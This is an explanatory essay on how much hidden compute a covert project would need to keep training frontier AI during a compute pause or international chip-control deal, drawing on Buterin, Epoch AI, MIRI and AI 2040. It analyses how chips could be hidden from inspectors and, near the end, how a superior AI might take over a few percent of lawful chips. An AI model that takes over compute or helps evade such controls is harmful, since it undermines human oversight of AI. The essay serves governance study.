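# How much hidden compute would be enough to continue frontier AI training during a pause

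## What a 90 percent compute cut leaves, and three meanings of "enough"

Modern AI systems run on specialised processors, and developers have usually needed more of them to build a more capable system. Several proposals for slowing AI down therefore target these chips. The most drastic would cut the world's available AI computing power, or "compute", by 90 percent or more for a year or two, which would give some people a reason to cheat by hiding chips. Researchers disagree about how many hidden chips would be enough to keep training models as good as the best ones, known as frontier models, partly because they count in different units and mean different things by "enough".

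### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a huge number of these operations at once. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, the most widely used one in 2023 and 2024. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Engineers measure the work in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

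A final training run is the long computation that sets the weights of a model the developer means to use or sell. The chips process a huge amount of text and other data in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each one, and the run occupies a large group of chips for weeks or months. Before the final run, researchers do many smaller experiments to find out which designs, data and settings work, and they discard most of the resulting models. Answering users' requests with the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, and serving a billion users takes a great many even though each request needs very few.

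Final training runs use only a minority of a frontier lab's compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, not final runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. A secret project that copies a known recipe can skip much of the experimenting and does not have to serve a billion users, but one that wants to find a better recipe needs compute for experiments too.

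### Buterin's soft pause

The 90 percent figure comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum. His essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) responds to critics from the AI safety community, who had told him that superintelligence might be only about six years away and that building defensive technology would not be fast enough. Buterin's first choice of regulation is legal liability for the harm AI does. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want the capability to cut available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment.

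Buterin sketches a mechanism built into the hardware. Manufacturers would put a trusted component in industrial AI equipment, but not in consumer devices, and the equipment would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the three bodies could not license one data centre and shut down its neighbour. They would have to keep all the equipment running or let it all stop. Buterin values this because a shutdown that relies on legal orders tends to accumulate exemptions, above all for armed forces.

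He stops short of 100 percent because a stricter target would mean kill switches in laptops or heavy pressure on small countries, and he wants neither. He also thinks a tenfold to hundredfold cut would be enough, since the quality of AI depends heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach, and a cut of that size could decide whether humans manage to stop a runaway system. He calls the scheme a stopgap, and expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

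In this design, the remaining 1 to 10 percent would be whatever the switch fails to reach, including consumer hardware and chips made before the rule. Other designs would instead license some chips to keep running. Permitted compute means chips that may lawfully run during a pause. Hidden compute means chips that the enforcing authorities do not know about or cannot locate. It comes on top of any remainder, because the authorities cannot count or switch off chips they cannot find.

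Those asking for limits in late 2026 include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors, whose *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a policy route to delaying superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants an international agreement that would stop the development of superintelligence and limit the size of the groups of chips that owners may run unmonitored.

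### How many chips the world has

Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents (H100e) to add them up. They divide a chip's speed by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

Converting H100-equivalents into operations per second depends on the number format. Chips can hold decimal numbers in longer or shorter formats, and they work faster on the shorter ones. Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers, because the major labs now use that format widely. MIRI counts operations on 16-bit numbers, at 990 trillion FLOP per second for each H100. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice MIRI's figure, so the same hidden cluster can look twice as powerful in one calculation as in another.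 The choice seldom matters for counting chips, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed of every chip and leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

The H100e unit also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. A stock of recent chips can therefore be more useful than its H100e count suggests, at least for running models.

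Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Some of these were not yet fully installed. About 16 million H100e were running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the total, so the first large part of any cut would be easier to carry out than the last.

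If the world has 20 million H100e, a 90 percent cut leaves about 2 million and a 99 percent cut about 200,000. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the use of 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A 90 percent cut would therefore leave the whole world with slightly more than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. A 99 percent cut would leave it with about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought more than three times that amount, roughly 660,000 H100e, into China by the end of 2025.

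Sales up to the middle of 2025 came to about 12 million H100e, and Li's growth factor of 2.6 brings the stock to about 31 million by the middle of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large sites with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the compute deployed worldwide, which implies a total of about 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, so 44 million is probably too high, and 31 million looks like the safer figure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that held through the second half of 2026, the total would end the year somewhat below 50 million.

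| Stock of AI chips | Total (H100e) | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 1.2–1.6 million | 120,000–160,000 |
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Sold by mid-2026 | about 31 million | about 3.1 million | about 310,000 |
| Sold by end of 2026, if growth held | about 48 million | about 4.8 million | about 480,000 |

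A fixed percentage cut therefore leaves more chips every year that the pause is delayed. Growth in the stock would, however, help a scheme like Buterin's. Chips already in service do not contain his signature component, so a rule on new production would at first control almost nothing. If the stock kept multiplying by 2.6 a year and no old chips retired, the scheme could switch off 90 percent of it after about two and a half years, and 99 percent after nearly five.

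### From chips to training compute

The size of a training run, its training compute, is the total number of FLOP spent on it. Four quantities determine it:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

A cluster always runs well below the speed on its specification sheet, because chips wait for data from their own memory and from each other, and some of them break down. Chips at scattered sites with slow links between them would achieve an even smaller share of that speed unless the developer adapted the training method to those links.

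A 99 percent cut would have left 200,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At MIRI's figure of 990 trillion FLOP per second per chip, and assuming the cluster achieves 40 percent of that speed, they would deliver about 7.9×10^19 FLOP per second, or 6.8×10^24 a day. The largest publicly known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The 200,000 chips would repeat it in 73 days, and two million chips would need about a week. Both times would halve if the run could do all its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and still achieve 40 percent.

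Grok 4 came out in July 2025, however, and labs have published little about the size of their later runs. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). Seventeen months of such growth would put the largest runs of December 2026 near 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4. The same 200,000 chips would then need two years, the length of the longest pause Buterin has in mind. The true time could easily be half or double this, since the estimate relies on a trend line and a guessed efficiency, but it depends heavily on when the pause begins.

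In the formula, half the chips running for twice as long give the same training compute. But a cheater cannot always make up for fewer chips by training longer, because a longer run gives inspectors more chances to find the hidden cluster, and a model that is ready only when the pause ends gains its owner little.

### Three tests of "enough"

The least demanding test is matching the frozen frontier, which means the hidden project trains a model as capable as the best one that existed when the pause began. This target stays fixed, and reaching it takes less compute as researchers find more efficient training methods, an improvement known as algorithmic efficiency. Without such improvement, a training run at the trend figure of 5×10^27 FLOP would take about 1.5 million H100s for 100 days, or about 400,000 for a year. Anyone who already holds a copy of the best model passes this test without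 any training chips, so it matters mainly for governments and firms that were behind when the pause started.

Maintaining the pre-pause pace of progress would take far more compute. One year in, the project would have to produce a model as good as the one the industry would have produced without a pause. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, that would mean a run of 2.5×10^28 FLOP, which takes about 7 million H100s for 100 days. A 90 percent cut might leave only 4.8 million chips at the end of 2026. After two years, the requirement would be five times larger again. These figures cover only a single training run, but the earlier pace also depended on experiments across the industry.

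How hard it is to surpass every developer who complies depends on what those developers do. If they all stop training, the frontier stays where it is, and a modest improvement on it gives the hidden project the most capable model in the world. If they keep refining their methods on permitted chips, the hidden project has to improve more to get ahead. A run with twice the frontier's training compute would need about 800,000 H100s for a year, so a project could fall far short of the pre-pause pace and still be ahead of every developer who complied.

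Which test matters depends on what one fears. Buterin worries about a fast contest between humans and a runaway AI, so for him the danger is a project that goes beyond what the rest of the world has. Someone who thinks today's best models are already dangerous in the wrong hands will be very worried even if a hidden project only matches them.

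## The case that a small hidden stock is enough

Training one finished model uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Most of the rest serve users, run experiments or train rival models, and a hidden project that wants one model could skip most of that work. People who think a small hidden stock is enough make this argument, and add that the stock needed keeps shrinking as training methods improve.

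### The size of a single run

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so most figures are outside estimates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a MIRI study, uses four figures. Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported the compute for Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI estimated it for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, was the largest known training run in late 2025.

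The newest estimate of training compute is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a *New York Times* figure from October 2026 of nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's first GPT model took 18 quintillion in 2018, about one fifty-millionth as much.

An H100 running at 40 percent of MIRI's figure of 990 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.25×10^22 FLOP in a year. Dividing each training run's total FLOP by that amount gives the number of H100s needed to repeat it in a year.

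| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | H100s for six months | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 530 | 260 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 3,400 | 1,700 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 6,100 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 | 10,600 | 5,300 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10^27 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

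Roughly 10,000 H100s running for six months would repeat GPT-5's final run. That is about 0.05 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Grok 4 would take 40,000 for a year, or 0.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra would take 80,000 for a year, which is 0.4 percent of the 2025 stock and about 0.26 percent of the larger mid-2026 stock.

What is known about GPT-4's training run suggests the method is about right. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data indicate that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of Epoch AI rates an H100 at about three A100s, so the run was equivalent to about 2,200 H100s for a year, compared with 1,700 in the table. OpenAI therefore seems to have used somewhat less than 40 percent of its chips' capacity, and a hidden project might do no better. However, training in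 8-bit numbers could halve every chip count in the table.

You's estimate for a run of 10^27 FLOP was at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. He was describing a run of about three months, and the same work spread over a year would need a quarter as many chips, which could be fewer than 80,000. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the time, and he thought that tying up half of them for so long would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them to answer users and run experiments. A hidden project has no users to serve, and it is in much less of a hurry if the rest of the world has stopped training.

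### How little that is

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, this one supplier ships the 80,000 needed in less than four days. Smugglers had moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about eight times the number needed.

Cost would not stop a government either. Rahman's figures work out to about $50,000 per H100, including its share of servers and networking. At that price, the hardware would cost about half a billion dollars for the GPT-5 run and about $4 billion for the GPT-6 Astra run, before electricity and staff. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

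A single site can now quickly complete a training run that looked enormous a few years ago. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published in December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre at the time could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. Lee expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or one roughly every three hours. That would be enough for four or five runs of GPT-6 Astra's size each month.

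These comparisons assume that GPT-6 Astra is close to the largest run so far, and it may not be. It used 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of the 5×10^27 that the trend of fivefold yearly growth since 2020 predicts for December 2026. Either growth has slowed or a lab has done a larger run without disclosing it. If the trend figure is right, matching the frontier would take about 400,000 H100s for a year, a little over 1 percent of the mid-2026 stock. That is still a small share, but 400,000 chips are far harder to hide than 40,000.

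The largest training run's share of the world's chips also tends to rise over time. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 2.6-fold, so if both trends hold, that share nearly doubles each year. A pause would stop this rise for a project that only wants to match the frozen frontier, and the argument for a small hidden stock is strongest in that case.

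The pause would also make a hidden cluster matter more. Cutting compute by 99 percent in mid-2026 would have left about 310,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A hidden cluster of 80,000 would have equaled about a quarter of that, and its owner could have used all of it to train one model.

### Limits that decay

The table holds training methods fixed, so it leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the number of H100s needed to repeat GPT-6 Astra in a year would fall from 80,000 to 40,000 after one year, 20,000 after two and 10,000 after three. The halving rate is only an illustration, since measured rates vary and are hard to interpret. At that rate, a rule that banned unregistered clusters above 50,000 chips would work at the start but fail within a year, even if no new chips were built.

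Recent results make a fast decline look plausible. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text from the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although bigger training runs, as well as better methods, may have contributed.

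The most dramatic case comes from Magic, a small company. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes training a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run cost about $0.5 million and took about half the compute that OpenAI spent on GPT-3 in 2020. If GPT-3 took 3×10^23 FLOP, the usual estimate, about a dozen H100s could complete Magic's run in a year. Magic then did a run ten times larger for about $4 million, and the resulting model beat every openly available base model at predicting text.

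A base model is the product of the first and usually largest stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions or work as an agent. The best closed models are also ahead of the open ones, so Magic has not shown that $4 million buys a frontier system. The price also covers the training run but not the research that produced the recipe. But Magic's result does show how far the hardware cost of reaching a fixed target can fall.

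In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers to humanity, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop registered sites from breaking the rules, keep newly made chips from escaping oversight, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. For each task, they look for a breaking point, the amount of compute below which the available methods stop working.

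Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring registered sites and tracking new chips will stay feasible even if dangerous models come to need much less compute. Inspectors at a registered site monitor every chip anyway and can cut the site's power as a last resort, and new chips come from a handful of factories. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and there are many more ordinary buildings to check. They also point out that if the authorities keep track of all new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. The remaining problem is then how many chips were already missing at that point.

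The same worry underlies MIRI's draft treaty, whose limits would be hard to justify if only training runs as large as today's largest could ever be dangerous. As Rahman summarises it, the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of Grok 4's total, and require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Even so, Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed the training limit within two years using clusters too small to register, and he proposes stricter registration rules to prevent this.

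This second step matters more the longer the pause lasts. If the number of chips needed halves every year, a hidden project would need a quarter as many at the end of a two-year soft pause as at the start. That is a serious loss for the enforcers, but a scheme designed with some margin could survive it. At the same rate, the number needed would take more than twelve years to fall from 80,000 to 16. A stopgap like Buterin's does not have to plan for a fall that large unless progress comes in a jump, but a permanent treaty does.

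### The fear of a method that needs only modest hardware

Some people do expect a jump in algorithmic efficiency. When the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, announced its *AI 2040* scenario on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that limits on giant clusters would gain time but might not prevent extinction by themselves. The commenter thinks that as long as researchers can publish freely, they will probably find a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhumanly capable AI could run "on modest hardware", and cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes as sharing this view. The commenter proposes restricting who may teach and publish the most advanced methods, much as the United States has restricted the publication of military radar research since the Second World War.

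If the commenter is right, almost any hidden stock of chips would be enough, including the consumer hardware that Buterin deliberately leaves alone. Even a perfect register of AI chips would not help. This version of the argument is more about whether limiting chips can work at all than about cheating during a pause.

Others in the discussion doubted it. One replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, a figure given without a source, so a small lab is unlikely to find such a method without massive compute. The same person agreed that the question was an important crux. Another participant would let algorithms keep improving but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. That is close to the opposite of the view that chip limits soon lose their effect.

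A third commenter objected that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for training while a model's size still limited its ability, but then withdrew the objection. In *AI 2040*, governments hold back algorithmic research and let the number of chips grow, so a great deal of hardware would be available to exploit a sudden breakthrough. The commenter thought a breakthrough would have a much smaller effect if governments restricted chips and let algorithms advance. A soft pause resembles that second scenario, so the objection has some force against the idea that a breakthrough would undo a pause overnight. Whoever made the breakthrough would still need enough chips to run a large model, and most of the world's chips would be switched off.

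Still, nobody in the exchange offered a way to estimate how likely such a method is. The possibility is a reason to worry about relying on chip limits alone for decades, but it provides no number to compare with the 80,000 chips for a year that known methods would need.

### Four assumptions behind the sum

Enough chips running for enough months will produce a finished model only if four conditions hold. The developers must already know which model design, data and training settings to use. They must have done their experiments before the pause, or be able to do them with little compute. Their chips must be able to train one model together, and must stay hidden until the run ends. Later sections test each condition.

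Engineers at several companies must know how to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model to pass that threshold, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A government without access to any of these engineers would have much more to learn.

The experiments are easier to overlook, because published figures for training compute cover only the final run. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A project could avoid most of that spending only if it settled for copying GPT-5.

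The 40 percent efficiency in the table applies to chips in one well-connected cluster, which is easier to find than scattered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s and consider satellites reliable for finding sites above that size. A cluster that could repeat GPT-5's training in six months would be right at that size, and one that could repeat GPT-6 Astra's in a year would be eight times that size.

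## The case that a hidden project would fall far behind

A hidden cluster that repeats GPT-6 Astra's training run produces a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, which may be outdated by then if everyone else has kept improving their models. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes the most detailed argument that a hidden project would fall behind in this way. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to track nearly all the world's AI chips, then continue building better AI slowly and under inspection. A cheater would have to keep up with that progress using perhaps half a percent of the chips.

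### The deal in Plan A

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. They recommend the plan and predict what would happen if governments adopted it, but they don't expect governments to do so. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

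Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, lists its three steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). First, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which he considers easy because so few companies design or make them. Second, they locate all existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia. Third, they move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit, using monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. Alexander reports the group's estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

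With the chips under inspection, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on what AI may do. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it for some years, at about the level of the best human experts. Most of the progress up to that point is meant to come from adding chips, because inspectors can count chips and guards can protect them, whereas a better algorithm would probably reach a hidden project as well. The lawful stock of chips therefore grows quickly in this scenario, while a hidden project struggles to get new ones.

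### How the estimate works

The group's supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States is equally competent at carrying out the plan. Under those assumptions, China could hold back between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80 percent interval), with a median of roughly 0.5 percent, without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. One author thinks a covert American project could hold back about the same share, though the group has studied that case less closely.

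The estimate is for proper AI chips. Ordinary devices would be a poor substitute. Plan A calculates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many.

In the branch of the story where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at that time, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development, so lawful researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the hidden project. The authors treat compute as a key driver of progress, in experiments as well as in final training runs. A team with one two-hundredth of the compute can still make discoveries but has to choose its experiments much more carefully.

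By the formula for training compute, half a million H100s at 40 percent of MIRI's speed figure would perform roughly 6×10^27 FLOP in a year. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27, they will reach about 2.5×10^28 by the start of 2029, and the hidden project would need four years to repeat one. If growth instead starts from the trend figure of 5×10^27, the project would need twenty years. Better training methods would shorten both times, and the cheater might obtain them, but even four years is a long time to spend reproducing a model that others already have.

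The authors most fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement. Alexander says the group calculates that a project with the full 1.5 percent of hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach one. A project with 500,000 chips would presumably need longer. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement adds that chips mostly break after about five years of use, so a hidden stock that nobody can replenish might not last the decade.

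One author writes that inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 chips, though the group is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. In the scenario, everyone is very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because of better lie detectors and methods for verifying AI use without exposing private data. The diversion estimates above are not reduced to account for projects that inspectors later find.

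These steps suggest that a hidden project would be small, slow and likely to be found. Even so, one of the authors puts the all-things-considered chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the participants to act, at around 20 percent. The same author thinks it possible that neither country will even attempt a large covert project. If the 20 percent already allows for that possibility, the risk once somebody does try must be higher. With even odds of an attempt, for example, it would be 40 percent. The authors expect a hidden project to fall far behind, but they are far from certain.

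The same author worries more about the deal itself collapsing. A colleague estimates a 50 percent chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The author judges a successful covert project to be about 1.3 times as bad as a collapse, but a collapse is two and a half times as likely.

The estimates also depend on when the deal starts. One author says covert projects become much more worrying if governments act only once AI can do all of a leading lab's coding, because the intelligence explosion would already be well under way. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that point. A cheater who started later could use the hidden chips to run AI systems capable of doing research, so the comparison of chip numbers would be less reassuring.

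### Three figures for the hidden share

The published figures are consistent, but they describe different things. Alexander writes of 98.5 percent of chips being tracked, and the remaining 1.5 percent is the most that China could hide. That is close to the 1.4 percent at the top of the supplement's interval. The supplement's median of 0.5 percent diverted describes a competent attempt with typical luck. The story uses one particular outcome, half a million hidden chips out of 200 million, or 0.25 percent. This is about half the median but well inside the interval.

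| Estimate | Share of world stock | Chips, if the stock is 200 million H100e | Time to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 5 months |
| The story's covert branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 2 months |
| Median for a competent project | 0.5% | 1 million | 1 month |
| Alexander's maximum | 1.5% | 3 million | 10 days |

Readers of the scenario also quote a median of 1.5 million hidden chips, which is 0.5 percent of 300 million. A stock of 200 million chips at the start of 2029 would reach 300 million in about five months if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, so the two medians are compatible if the deal takes effect around the middle of that year.

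The last column of the table uses the earlier figure of 80,000 H100s for a year. Every project in the table could repeat, within five months, the largest training run publicly known in late 2026. So the AI Futures Project does not dispute that a small hidden stock can train a powerful model. Most of its argument depends on its expectation that the frontier of 2029 will be far beyond GPT-6 Astra.

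A fixed percentage also gives less assurance as the world builds more chips, as one of the authors points out. To be sure that nobody had hidden 80,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 percent of the mid-2026 stock of 31 million, or 99.96 percent of a stock of 200 million. Finding 98.5 percent would fall far short in both cases, so a country that wanted only to reproduce today's best models could probably do so without being caught.

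Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt that even 98.5 percent is achievable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is 3.3 percent of all the chips sold by then. Its 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low end is about 1.5 percent. These chips escaped American export controls, and many of them might turn up once Chinese and American inspectors were searching together. But a smuggled chip's customer records are likely to be false or to stop at a middleman, so the method Alexander describes would not work well for finding it. If smuggling did not keep pace with the market, the smuggled share would shrink as the stock grew, and the same 660,000 chips would be only 0.33 percent of 200 million.

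### Doubts about the slow hidden project

Some readers found it implausible that a government with half a million of the best chips would make so little progress. The author who replied relied mainly on the ratio of 500,000 to 200 million. One of these readers also asked whether a long slowdown would use up the lead of the countries that complied. The author answered that this would happen only if inspectors could not catch cheating after the chips were diverted, but that they could find the project at any later time.

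Another reader objected that the hardware was not small in absolute terms. By this reader's figures, 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), and a human brain needs about one petaFLOP per second. If somebody knew how to use those chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, the hidden project would have more than enough. The author replied that the figure does not account for detection, and that Plan A holds back progress on algorithms for this reason. The reader then asked what would stop the hidden project from discovering the forbidden algorithms itself. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow it down, but nothing in the plan would stop it.

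A hidden project could use discoveries made elsewhere, because Plan A would make companies publish their AI research so that governments and outside experts can check it. One author estimates that under this policy 38 percent of all progress in capabilities would leak to covert projects in usable form. The leak would fall to 24 percent if only selected auditors could see the research and report on it, and to 7 percent if those auditors were also cut off almost entirely from the outside world. The author accepts the leak for the sake of better regulation, provided that algorithmic progress is slow enough and covert projects are either tiny or likely to be found.

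The scenario includes a case that tests these conditions. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning new skills after its release. According to the scenario, this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other before both countries agree on a ban, and by then the results have been public for some time.

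One commenter on the announcement doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's invented example, an Indian company publishes a new training method that makes its model subtly smarter, and companies in Europe and the United States copy it before American officials have raised it with their Indian counterparts. Presidents with many other problems are then slow to act on ambiguous measurements. The commenter is much more confident that governments could control chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines. Dean conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, because publication alone would not discourage enough research.

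If the commenter is right, a hidden project would get better methods faster than the authors expect. But lawful developers would get the same methods and apply them to 200 times as many chips. So the leak is a stronger reason to doubt that hidden projects would stay below some dangerous level of ability than to doubt that they would stay behind.

The last group of objections is about how officials would judge the evidence. The supplement estimates how much China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, but officials would still have to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. One critic of the plan noticed that the monitoring works in most of the failure scenarios in its appendix. The deal fails in those scenarios because regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, or because decision-makers underestimate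 a risk when they want their own project to succeed. If officials explain away ambiguous evidence, a country could hide more than 0.5 percent and keep it hidden for longer.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this worry more specific by comparing the plan with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can see it, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. The essay also criticizes Plan A for having no way to settle disputes except bargaining between the powers. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement significantly better than no deal.

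That is a fair defence of the plan, but it does not justify the numbers. The supplement assumes a competent American response, so the chance of a slow or divided one has to be counted elsewhere. That chance may be one reason the author's overall risk estimate is as high as 20 percent.

### Hidden chips when everyone else has stopped

Plan A also sketches a complete halt to frontier AI, called Plan S. In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter suggested going further and destroying a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. A Plan A author at the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. However, the author said a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain a great deal of strategic advantage under a halt, while it would gain little under Plan A.

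The author described a world in 2040 where people have learned to live without advanced computing and talks on restarting AI safely are dragging on. The covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030, so its 100,000 chips can do what would have taken 1 to 10 million with 2030 methods. The project is a few years away from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more.

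Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips are one two-thousandth of a stock of 200 million, and lawful AI systems that are probably far more capable can help defend against whatever the hidden project produces. After a halt, the same chips might be the only ones in the world training a frontier model. In that case, the project can take the lead even if its progress is slow.

The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that if governments were frightened enough to destroy their own chip industry, neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, and no one else seemed able to run one that large. The commenter thought there was an over 70 percent chance that spies would uncover a covert project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. The commenter also argued that a superior AI would have fewer resources in a world without large computing clusters and robots. Under Plan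 A, it might take over a few percent of the lawful chips and connect itself to an existing robot economy, but after a halt it would have to build all of that where others could see it.

Another participant answered that countries that think AI is very dangerous would still be tempted to cheat. They would set a lower limit in the treaty, but each could gain an advantage by going slightly above it. The commenter countered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. The original respondent did not think the comparison between the two plans was obvious. The argument about bombing seems to weaken the case for a ten-year covert project, but it matters little for one that could finish in a few months.

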